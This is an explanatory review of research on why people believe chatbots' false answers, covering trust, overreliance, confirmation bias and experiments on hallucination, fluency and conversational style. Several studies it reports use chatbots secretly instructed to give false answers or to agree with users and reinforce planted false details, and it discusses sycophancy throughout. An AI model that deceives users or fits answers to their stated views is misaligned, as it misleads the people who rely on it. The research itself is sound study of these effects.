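# Trust in chatbots, acceptance of their errors, and confirmation bias

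## How does trusting a chatbot differ from confirmation bias?

A chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to whatever a user types. Modern chatbots run on large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text to produce likely and useful replies. Some of these replies are false, and people sometimes believe them. One possible explanation is that people trust the chatbot more than its record warrants. Another is that they accept an answer because it suits what they already think, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. A third is that the model fitted its answer to the user's opinion.

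Suppose a chatbot tells three people that antibiotics shorten a common cold. This is false, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics work on bacteria. One person has believed the claim for years, one doubts it, and one has never thought about it. If all three end up convinced, the explanation is not the same for each. The doubter had no existing belief for the answer to confirm, so either something about the source or the argument that came with the answer must have persuaded her. The undecided person had no belief to protect either. The believer's agreement is harder to explain, because trust in the chatbot and attachment to his old belief both predict it, so his agreement alone can't show which was at work.

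### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary comes from earlier research on autopilots and industrial controls. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as an attitude in which a person expects someone or something to help with a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose by it. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape this attitude, which influences whether the person intends to use the machine. If circumstances allow, the intention leads to actual use, called reliance. A pilot may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, and an overworked clerk may paste in a chatbot's answer despite thinking poorly of chatbots.

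Researchers still use the word "reliance" a little loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts a willingness or intent to rely as reliance, whereas *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) uses the word only for observable actions. The narrower usage seems safer, because how people feel about a source doesn't match what they do with its answers often enough to matter.

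Overreliance is the acceptance of an AI's answer when the answer is wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) also count handing the system a decision it should not make, and they stress that overreliance is an act, regardless of the feeling behind it. Their example is a programmer who accepts code with a security hole despite knowing enough to catch it. The opposite failure is underreliance, the rejection of a correct answer, which *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes as understudied and potentially just as harmful. Efforts to eliminate overreliance have to consider underreliance too, because a user who rejects every answer never overrelies.

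The definition of overreliance does not include a cause, but Ibrahim and colleagues are not quite consistent about this. In one place they describe overreliance as the behavioural consequence of excessive trust. In another they allow that people with no disposition to trust a model may still go along with it because checking would take more time or thought than they have. The second account is better, because the first makes excessive trust part of what overreliance means, so every accepted error counts as proof of too much trust.

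Three more terms help explain why chatbots make errors and why people accept them. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a language model presents as fact. In one brief, for example, lawyers cited six court cases that a model had invented. Hallucinations are hard to spot because they are worded as fluently and confidently as the model's true statements. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answers to the view the user has stated or implied. Automation bias is a person's tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for themselves. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Confirmation bias explains that accident poorly, unless the crew's expectation that the instrument was right counts as the belief they were protecting.

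### Biased search, weighing and recall

Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, reviewed several decades of experiments and defined the term as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour an existing belief or hypothesis. People with the bias usually think they are weighing the evidence fairly, unlike a defence lawyer who deliberately presents only the helpful evidence. Nickerson finds good evidence of the bias both in people defending beliefs they want to keep and in people with no stake in the answer, so it does not require a motive.

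The classic demonstration of biased search used something nobody has feelings about, the numbers 2, 4 and 6. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that these numbers obeyed a simple rule. To discover it, the students wrote down their own triples, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each triple fitted. They were to announce a rule only when highly confident of it. One student tried 8 10 12, then 14 16 18, then 20 22 24, then 1 3 5, heard "yes" every time, and announced that the rule was to add two to get the next number. The actual rule was that the numbers increase. Every triple that obeys her rule also obeys the actual one, so testing more of them would never have shown her that she was wrong.

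Six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule, and one never announced any. On average, the six had tried eight triples before announcing a rule, and the 22 had tried fewer than four. After Wason rejected a rule, the student's next triple still fitted it in more than half of the cases, and some students announced the same rule again in different words. Wason compared them to a believer in magic who blames a failed spell on its pronunciation.

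Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that the students were using a positive test strategy, which means testing a hypothesis by looking at cases where it predicts that something will be present. This differs from avoiding evidence against their ideas, and it is often the quickest way to find such evidence. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 have a disease, and a doctor's theory of risk factors picks out 100 people, 60 of whom are ill. The theory is wrong about the 40 healthy people in the risk group and the 40 ill people outside it. A doctor who examines someone in the risk group has a 40% chance of finding a counterexample, compared with 40 in 9,900, or about 0.4%, outside it.

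The general result requires that the hypothesis cover about as many cases as the thing it is meant to predict, and that this thing occur in fewer than half of all cases. If its frequency is p, a positive test is then (1 − p)/p times as likely to expose an error as a negative one, or 99 times as likely in the town example. Most things that people try to explain occur in a minority of cases, so the habit of positive testing serves them well. Wason designed his task so that it would not. Every triple that fit his students' guessed rules also fit the true rule, so only a triple that broke the guessed rule could reveal the mistake. Similarly, an advertiser who believes that television commercials work, when in fact any visual advertising works, cannot discover his mistake while he buys only television commercials. Klayman and Ha also point to a variant in which the experimenters called the two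 kinds of triple DAX and MED instead of "yes" and "no". Participants made even fewer negative tests than usual but succeeded far more often, because they now had two rules to find and ran positive tests on each.

Someone who suspects that antibiotics help with colds and asks a chatbot "do antibiotics help with colds?" is running a positive test. This is fine as long as the chatbot would say no if the suspicion were false.

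People also tend to choose information that agrees with their views. *Feeling validated versus being correct* (2009), a meta-analysis of studies that offered a choice between agreeing and opposing information, found a preference for the agreeing kind of 0.36 standard deviations. This is a moderate effect, so many people may still read the other side.

Biased weighing occurs once a person has the evidence in front of them. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) showed 48 undergraduates who supported or opposed capital punishment two supposed studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters crime and one suggesting that it does not. Both groups found the methods and results of the study that supported their own view more convincing. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* found that mixed evidence only infrequently drives people apart, although many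 later writers took that to be the lesson of the 1979 study, and that some apparent polarisation is people with no position arriving at a moderate one. The 1979 study is therefore better used as evidence of biased weighing than of polarisation.

Biased recall has the weakest support of the three. Nickerson cites work in which participants remembered evidence as fitting their theories better than it had. But the meta-analysis in *Do Attitudes Affect Memory?* found this effect only inconsistently. Experiments by the same researchers suggest this is because people often study an argument they disagree with closely, perhaps to answer it, and so remember it fairly well.

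Nickerson's review describes an experiment in which people tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones and received invented scores, high for some and low for others. After the experimenters explained that the scores were arbitrary, people with high scores still rated themselves as better at the task than people with low scores did. Apparently, people can keep a belief they took from a source even after the source is discredited. So the person who had no view about antibiotics and took the chatbot's word for it may soon defend that answer as their own belief.

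### The same answer in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difference between trust and confirmation bias easier to see. It is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. For a yes-or-no claim that a source affirms,

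posterior odds = prior odds × r/(1 − r)

where the prior odds are the user's odds before the answer, the posterior odds are the odds after it, and r is the user's estimate of the chance that the source is right. The fraction r/(1 − r) compares how often such a source would affirm a true claim with how often it would affirm a false one. In this little model r is trust, expressed as a number.

Suppose the doubter gives the antibiotics claim a 20% chance and thinks the chatbot is right nine times out of ten. The fraction is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so her odds go from 0.25 to 2.25 and her belief rises to 69%. If the chatbot is in fact right only 60% of the time on questions of this kind, the fraction should have been 1.5, which would have raised her odds to 0.375 and her belief to only 27%. The gap between 69% and 27% comes from misplaced trust. Lee and See would call it a failure of calibration, their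 term for the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do.

If the chatbot really were right nine times in ten, the doubter would still end up 69% confident in a false claim, and she would have made no mistake in her reasoning. Good sources are sometimes wrong, so accepting a single error does not show that someone trusts too much.

The model treats confirmation bias as a discount on contrary advice, meaning advice that goes against the user's existing view. One simple way to write the discount is to raise r/(1 − r) to the power 0.3, an illustrative value, when the advice is contrary and to leave it unchanged when the advice agrees. On the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, where separate pieces of evidence add up), contrary advice then moves the user only 30% as far as it should. The doubter still rates the chatbot at 0.9, but the discount reduces r/(1 − r) from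 9 to about 1.93, and her belief reaches only 33%.

The table gives the same calculation for all three readers, who start at 80%, 50% and 20%.

| Reader | Before the answer | Trusts the chatbot at 90% | Trusts it at 60% | Trusts it at 90%, discounts contrary advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 80% | 97% | 86% | 97% |
| Undecided | 50% | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Doubter | 20% | 69% | 27% | 33% |

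Too much trust makes both the believer and the doubter more likely to accept the chatbot's answer, and it raises the doubter's acceptance by more percentage points. Confirmation bias appears only in the doubter's row, where it leads her to discount the answer. If the answer is false, this makes confirmation bias look helpful, and by luck it puts her within a few points of a well-calibrated reader. But she would resist a sound correction just as firmly when the chatbot is right.

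The discount also reproduces the uneven weighing that Lord and colleagues described. Suppose a believer who gives a claim an 80% chance of being true and a doubter who gives it 20% both read one report on each side, from sources they rate at 0.9. Without the discount, the reports cancel and neither reader's estimate changes. With it, the believer's estimate rises to 95% and the doubter's falls to 5%. If such polarisation is uncommon outside the model, most people probably don't apply a discount as steep as 0.3 to most subjects.

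The causes are harder to separate than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, people may be slow to respond to evidence in general. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022) note in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* that earlier research found people tend to underweight both new evidence and their own prior beliefs, though with much variation. If people applied the power 0.3 to every answer, the doubter would still end at 33%, but the believer would end at 89% instead of the 97% that the biased believer reaches. Confirmation bias means giving more weight to advice that agrees than to advice that disagrees, so a doubter's reluctance is little evidence of it until we know how the same person treats advice that agrees.

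Another complication is that r can change. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2021) compares several Bayesian accounts of how a listener should treat a source of uncertain quality, which differ in their assumptions and in the behaviour that results. The basic idea is that a surprising claim is also evidence about the speaker. Suppose each reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the chatbot is always right on such matters and a 20% chance that it is guessing, which averages out at r = 0.9. After one "yes" about antibiotics, the doubter's confidence that the chatbot is always right falls to 62%, and the believer's rises to 86%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they will give the chatbot's next answer different weight, and to an onlooker the doubter may seem to be dismissing advice because she dislikes it. Over a long conversation, then, people's trust in a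 chatbot comes to depend on their prior beliefs, even if they have no bias.

Misplaced trust and confirmation bias are both ways of mishandling an answer that would have been the same for any reader. Sycophancy affects the answer itself, because a sycophantic model gives different readers different answers. Nickerson's review describes a similar effect between people. People trying to learn whether a stranger is an extrovert tend to ask questions to which an extrovert would say yes, and strangers tend to say yes whatever their character. The interviewer may then interpret the replies fairly and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the interviewer's own guess helped to produce them.

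If the believer and the doubter each mention their opinion before asking about antibiotics, a sufficiently sycophantic chatbot tells the believer yes and the doubter no. Both trust the chatbot at 0.9 and discount nothing, so his belief rises to 97% and hers falls to 3%. Someone who saw only their beliefs before and after would probably diagnose confirmation bias, though neither of them has it.

These users overestimate how strongly a chatbot's agreement supports their view. If a chatbot echoes the user's stated view half of the time and otherwise gives an answer that is right 90% of the time, it will agree with a believer in 95% of cases when the claim is true and in 55% when it is false. Its agreement is then about 1.7 times as likely when the claim is true, compared with 9 times for a chatbot that never echoes the user. This should raise a believer's confidence from 80% to 87%. Its disagreement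 is as strong as evidence from a chatbot that never echoes, because it disagrees with a believer in 45% of cases when the claim is false and in 5% when it is true, which is a ratio of 9.

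## Do people accept a chatbot's errors when they have no belief to protect?

People often ask chatbots about things they have no opinion on, like the person who had never thought about antibiotics and colds. If they accept a false answer, confirmation bias explains little. Several experiments come close to this situation because their questions were so obscure or difficult that few participants could have had a firm view.

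### Film details that few people remember

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked a total of 3,132 people the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* and the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They picked details that people seldom write about online because a language model trained mostly on online text is likely to invent answers about them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

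Participants could always decline to answer, and the researchers mainly measured how often they did. Two researchers read the responses and counted blanks, random typing and "I don't know" as declining. They counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

In the first experiment, 314 people answered the questions, and a randomly chosen group could send each question to the model first. People with the model declined to answer 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for the others. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 310 people, in which anyone who asked for advice saw one of three answers saved from the first experiment. The gap widened to 3% versus 44%.

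Participants lost no money for wrong answers in these two experiments, so they might have repeated the chatbot's suggestion without believing it. In the other three, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing if they declined to answer. In the third experiment, the researchers also asked the 812 participants how confident they were. In the fourth, with 843 participants, they dropped the confidence question in case it encouraged guessing, and reminded people of the payment rule before every question. In the fifth, with 853 participants, they showed the model's answer beside every question, whether or not the participant wanted it.

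| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third (advice on request) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third (advice on request) | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth (advice on request) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth (advice on request) | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth (advice unasked) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
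| Fifth (advice unasked) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In every row, people with the chatbot almost stopped saying "I don't know" and got fewer answers right. When the advice appeared without their asking and they earned nothing for accuracy, wrong answers rose from 38% of the questions to 92%. About 33 points of that rise came from fewer "I don't know" answers, and about 20 came from fewer right answers.

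The lost right answers are hard to explain by confirmation bias. Some people who would have been right presumably had a faint memory of the film and gave it up for the chatbot's version instead of protecting it. Others would only have guessed correctly, since the researchers accepted "a car" for Monica's vehicle and green, brown or blue for the turtle.

Unpaid participants seem to have copied almost all of the chatbot's answers. Two of the 18 saved answers were acceptable under the researchers' scoring (one gave a green turtle and one a white football kit), so someone who copied everything would have got about 11% right. The unpaid groups with AI got 7% to 11% right.

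Participants also seem to have believed the answers they copied. In the third experiment, the average confidence of unpaid participants was 30 out of 100 without the chatbot and 76 with it. Under Bayes' rule, a user who starts out undecided and thinks a source is right 76% of the time should be 76% confident in its answer. This suggests that participants thought the chatbot was right about three times in four. It may be that accurate on film questions in general, but it was right far less often on the ones in the experiment.

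This also helps explain why offering money did so little to get people to say "I don't know" again. When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one costs, you should expect to gain by answering whenever you are more than 50% sure, and the paid participants with AI were 74% sure on average. Their results in the third experiment imply an average loss of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 7 cents for paid participants without AI, who also guessed more than they should have.

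Payment made people a little warier of the chatbot. They consulted it on about 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in the third experiment, and on about 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the fourth. The share of right answers among people with AI rose by five to seven percentage points. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would make people decline more often and that the chatbot would reduce this effect. The results didn't support this prediction. Payment increased the rate of declining by at most a few percentage points in some groups and by up to nine in others, and the increase was not reliably smaller with the chatbot.

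Answers that appeared unasked had much the same effect as ones people asked for, so the effect can't be explained entirely by people feeling committed to advice they took the trouble to request. But we still don't know that trust was the cause. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest instead that a ready answer makes committing oneself seem to have fewer downsides, or that fluent wording suppresses the feeling of uncertainty that would otherwise make someone pause. Participants may also have assumed that researchers wouldn't give them a useless tool.

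These experiments measure how often people accept errors, not the net effect of using AI. The researchers chose questions that the model would get wrong, which partly explains the fall in accuracy. In sample answers published with the results, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered five of the six questions acceptably. Someone who copied either model would have got 83% right, about three times the score of people without AI.

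### When the wrong answer is also the tempting one

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. Their three experiments used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer tends to come to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

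Some participants could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and a wrong answer to others, at random, with a short justification either way. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and solved 46% of the puzzles. The 238 people with the chatbot solved 71% of the puzzles on which it was right and 32% of those on which it was wrong. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Their overall confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

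The 80% figure may include people who reached the wrong answer on their own, because the planted errors were the intuitive wrong answers. A person who thinks "10 cents" and then reads "10 cents" in the chat counts as following the chatbot, even though she only agreed with it.

Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong still reached the right answer about 20% of the time, compared with 46% for people working alone in the first experiment. If the two groups were equally good at the puzzles, the chatbot's error replaced a right answer in roughly 26 cases out of 100, and in another 54 the participant would have been wrong anyway. The true number may be lower than 26, because people who enjoy effortful thinking opened the chat less often in the first experiment, so those who opened it were probably somewhat worse at the puzzles.

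So prior intuition explains a good part of the errors. A hunch formed a few seconds earlier is a weak belief, but people may take seeing it repeated by the chatbot as a reason to stop thinking, which would be a mild form of confirmation bias. Shaw and Nave didn't ask participants for their own answers before they opened the chat, so the results can't separate this bias from trust in the chatbot. However, participants' accuracy fell well below that of people working alone, so the chatbot must also have caused errors that people wouldn't have made on their own.

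Shaw and Nave measured trust in AI with a questionnaire. In the first experiment, each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. This is consistent with trust causing acceptance, but participants filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles, so following the chatbot may have led some of them to report more trust.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit made them worse at the puzzles but hardly changed how often they followed a wrong answer they had asked for (72%, against 75% without the limit). In the third, some of the 450 participants could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also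 followed slightly more of its right answers, so they had not just become more suspicious of all its answers.

This is a bigger change than payment produced in the film experiments. Feedback may be the reason, since it showed people that the chatbot made mistakes, but Shaw and Nave always gave money and feedback together. Puzzles also reward effort in a way that film trivia doesn't, because people can work out the price of the ball by thinking about it but can't work out the colour of a turtle that way.

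The students in one medical trial seem to have had no useful intuition. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 111 students 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The students had finished their foundational courses but not begun their main hospital training. They were in three groups of 37. One group got no explanations, one got correct AI-generated explanations, and one got misleading ones, which often went from true premises to a false conclusion.

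*Study* (Solan, 2026), a news report on the trial, gives the three groups' accuracy as 21%, 23% and 9%. If each question had five options, as is common, guessing would produce 20% right answers, so the students without explanations did barely better than chance. Guessing would also put a quarter of the wrong answers on any particular wrong option. The option that the misleading explanations promoted received 25% of the wrong answers in the group without explanations and 70% in the group that read them. Those shares equal about 20% and 64% of all answers, respectively.

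Confirmation bias can hardly explain this, and neither can simple trust in AI. A student who trusted the AI should have followed correct explanations about as readily as misleading ones, yet correct explanations raised accuracy by only two points. The misleading explanations may have pointed more clearly to one option or been more persuasive, since the researchers designed them to promote a particular wrong answer. In an editorial on the trial, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) suggest that learners gain shallower knowledge from fluent, ready-made answers. That doesn't explain much here, because a student can pick the recommended option without understanding the explanation.

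The trial is therefore stronger evidence that a persuasive argument can mislead people who are guessing than that medical students trust chatbots. Students' confidence rose with both correct and misleading explanations, from 1.42 to about 1.9 on a three-point scale. Students who read correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but this difference largely disappeared with misleading explanations.

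### Errors about things people had seen or could look up

Participants in the film experiments had little besides memory to check the chatbot against. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) also gave participants videos that contained the answers. They asked 917 people three rounds of three questions about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the Titan submersible disaster. Each round came with three videos, which were under a minute long for some participants and between one and five minutes long for others.

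One group had only the videos. A second group also had an assistant, built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that tried to answer truthfully. A third had the same assistant for two rounds, but in the last round the researchers secretly instructed it to give plausible false answers, which it did more than 90% of the time.

The false answers only slightly lowered the scores of participants who watched the relevant part of a video, to nine points below the videos-only group for short videos and five points below for long ones. But participants gave 45% of their answers about short videos, and 60% of those about long ones, without having watched the relevant part. Only about 20% of these answers were right. In the videos-only group, people who skipped the relevant part of a long video were still right about half the time, perhaps because they already knew something about the events. The false answers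 must have displaced much of this knowledge or guesswork, unless people who skip videos when they have an assistant know less to begin with. That's possible, because Møller and colleagues didn't assign anyone to watch or skip.

Average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 whether people had an honest assistant, a deceptive one or none. But a few participants seemed to grow suspicious. The share who asked the assistant and then went to the video rose from 8% to 16% for short videos and from 10% to 14% for long ones when the assistant was deceptive.

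These participants had some reason to trust the assistant. Suppose someone starts with no idea how reliable it is and confirms six of its answers in the first two rounds. By Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, the chance that the next answer is right is 7/8, or about 88%. Accepting a false seventh answer is then bad luck more than bad judgement. Møller and colleagues also attribute their results to the combination of earlier helpful answers and later false ones. We can't infer from these results that people would trust a chatbot that had been unreliable from the start.

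A witness to an event also has her own evidence, though she may not remember every detail an interviewer brings up. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery at a shop. Some participants then took a memory test straight away, while others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of these was whether there was a security camera where the robbers dropped off the car, although the robbers had arrived on foot.

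Each participant answered the questions through an online survey, a scripted chatbot, or a chatbot that used a language model to comment on each answer. The researchers instructed the language model to agree with participants and reinforce their answers. When a participant confirmed that there was a camera, the chatbot replied that this was correct and that the camera had probably captured crucial footage of the vehicle.

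On the memory test, participants accepted 11% of the false details if they had answered no questions beforehand, 22% after the survey, 27% after the scripted chatbot and 36% after the chatbot that commented. A week later, the rate was still about 37% for the chatbot that commented, but it had risen to 20% for participants who had answered no questions and 29% for those who took the survey. The gap narrowed because these two groups made more mistakes.

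Having an AI ask the questions had little or no detectable effect. The difference between the survey and the scripted chatbot was small enough to be chance, although the researchers had told participants that they were talking to an AI police chatbot. The commenting chatbot did have an effect, but it came from agreeing with people. By design, someone who said that there was no such camera should have had that correct answer reinforced, so the damage presumably fell on those who had not corrected the false detail. The result is therefore partly an effect of sycophancy.

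*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with 180 people, in which chatbots slipped small falsehoods into conversations about an article participants had read. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, this produced false memories and made participants less confident when recalling accurate information. The researchers tested memory only immediately afterwards, on material that had no personal importance to participants.

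### Why the rates differ

The studies report very different acceptance rates, partly because they count different things. The table shows each rate beside the closest comparable figure for people who did not get the AI's false answer.

| Study | What the rate counts | With the AI's errors | Without them | Non-AI source of the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Wrong answers to film questions, unpaid, experiments 3 to 5 | 88–92% | 38–55% | None |
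| Shaw and Nave | Wrong answers followed after opening the chat, first experiment | 80% | 54% wrong when working alone | None |
| Møller and colleagues | Wrong answers from people who skipped the relevant part of a long video | About 80% | About 50% | None |
| Teng and colleagues | Choices of the promoted wrong option | About 64% | About 20% | None |
| Chan and colleagues | False details accepted on the first memory test | 36% | 11% | Survey, 22% |

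These percentages depend heavily on which cases are counted. Shaw and Nave's 80% leaves out the puzzles on which people never opened the chat. When those are included, participants read and followed a wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles where the chatbot would have given one. The film figures include every question, as well as mistakes that had nothing to do with the chatbot.

Prior knowledge also matters, probably more than anything else. Participants who had watched the right part of a video mostly kept to the right answer, while people asked about an obscure film had no comparable knowledge to rely on. Experts and novices differ in the same way. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), describes an experiment in which fluent explanations from an AI that was wrong reduced laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about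 21%. Physicians' accuracy held steady, and medical students deferred to the wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that users were more confident in their wrong answers when they had help from a language model.

The errors also varied in how believable they were. In the medical trial, 82% of students who saw the most persuasive explanations chose the promoted option, compared with 18% of those who saw no explanations for the same questions. On questions with less persuasive explanations, the figures were 42% and 23%. An average acceptance rate therefore depends heavily on how persuasive the researchers made the falsehoods. In the video experiment, the false answers also had the advantage of following two rounds of mostly true ones.

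In each of these studies, people who got the AI's errors made more mistakes than people who didn't, including on questions where few of them can have had a belief to protect. The direction of that difference is more stable than the rate at which people accepted the errors, so neither 36% nor 92% is a reliable general rate.

### Would people accept the same errors from a person or a web page?

Four of the five studies in the table can't answer this question. Marcoccia and colleagues, Shaw and Nave, and Teng and colleagues compared people who had AI advice with people who had none, and the comparison group in Møller and colleagues' study had only the videos. According to one of the saved film answers, the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix* has a boar's head on its bow. Many participants might also have believed a stranger who told them this.

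Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the deference they found is unusual. In earlier research on advice, people typically moved only about a third of the way from their own opinion towards an adviser's. But that comparison only works if people start with an opinion, and many participants had none about the turtle.

Inflated confidence isn't unique to chatbots either. Marcoccia and colleagues cite experiments in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. Møller and colleagues describe a study by Spatharioti and colleagues that directly compared search tools. People who searched with a language model were faster than people who used ordinary search, and about as accurate when the model was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. The comparison helps show which tool serves people better, but isolating the effect of the source would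 have required web pages with the same errors as the model.

Chan and colleagues' survey contained the same false details as their chatbots, so it is the fairest comparison in the group. It gave no clear sign that people believe a falsehood more readily because it comes from an AI. Chan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a social robot gave people false information before a memory test. The robot misled them about as much as a human did.

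## What about a conversation makes its errors easier to believe?

Unlike a web page or a survey question, a chatbot's answer responds to the user personally, reads smoothly, often runs to several paragraphs and seldom sounds unsure. Any of these traits could make a false answer easier to believe. To isolate the effect of one, researchers have to vary it while keeping the facts the same. When researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute tuned language models to be warmer, the models also became less accurate, so simply comparing a warm model with its original would confuse the effect of warmth with the effect of extra errors.

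### Conversational manner

Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a conversational manner makes false information more credible. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, and each person sent it one question from a prepared list. The assistant gave everyone false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, but it was highly conversational with some people and less so with others. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that people found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational, but gives no figure for the difference.

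Liao and Sundar explain this by the negative machine heuristic, a mental shortcut that assumes machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. In their account, a chatty reply makes this assumption less likely to come to mind, so people trust the machine more. Manner would then affect trust fairly directly, by changing what people think they are dealing with. But Liao and Sundar randomly assigned the manner and not the heuristic, so it is less certain that weakening the heuristic raised trust. People also have a favourable heuristic, that machines are more objective and accurate than humans, and a chatbot that seems more human might lose some of that advantage.

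The experiment also tested a verification tool. Some participants had no way to check the reply, and some saw only a small icon warning that it might be wrong. Others had a button that showed whether evidence backed the reply. Some of them had to click it to continue, and the rest could ignore it. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who could ignore the button clicked it. People who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, so the compulsory button is the fairer test, but McVerry doesn't report its effect separately.

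Every reply in Liao and Sundar's experiment was false, so it can't show whether a conversational manner makes people believe everything more or only makes errors harder to spot. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) included true statements as well. In that study, 405 people in Poland read four short health texts presented as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. Two of the texts were true, including one saying that vitamin C doesn't prevent infections, and two were false, including one saying that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. Participants rated each text's credibility from 1 to 5.

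| Presented as | True texts | False texts |
|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 |

The format made no reliable difference to the scores of the true texts. The false texts scored 0.38 points higher as a ChatGPT conversation than as an article, a little under half a standard deviation. They scored even higher as a forum post, where the supposed author was a human. The formats differed in more than their conversational style, because the forum username hinted at medical expertise and the article had a photograph. All the false texts scored below the midpoint of 3 on average, so the chat format made people less sure that the claims were false but didn't convince them that the claims were true.

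Two older experiments kept both the facts and the wording the same. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) gave a total of 1,222 people short answers to general questions, such as what to do if you meet a wolf. The answers appeared as an encyclopedia entry, as a chat reply typing itself out on the screen, or as speech from a voice assistant. Half of the answers contained errors, some of which people could spot without any prior knowledge, such as the advice to make loud noises so that the wolf wouldn't notice you.

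People found the conversational versions more credible overall. Presentation accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained in the first experiment, and about 3% in the second. People were also worse at telling accurate answers from faulty ones when they heard the answers than when they read the encyclopedia entry. With the typed chat, they were clearly worse only in the second experiment.

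We can't assume that people believe a chatbot more whenever it sounds more human, because different aspects of its manner can have different effects. *The Decision to Verify* found that people agreed more with a chatbot's wrong answers when it was warmer. But Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found that a polite AI made people taking a difficult quiz less susceptible to its errors. Jonas and Taddicken, in *Empathic, humorous, and…trustworthy?*, asked Germans to rate a talking AI as it explained science. Empathy made it seem more trustworthy, while humour briefly made it seem less trustworthy. Kellij and Kerstholt (2025), in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, showed 606 people videos of chatbot conversations and found that humanlike language made no difference to their trust.

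### Fluency

A 2026 experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands used conversations about *The Lord of the Rings* in which the chatbot was either eloquent or curt, and its information was either correct or incorrect. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated the eloquent chatbot with incorrect information as highly as the curt one with correct information.

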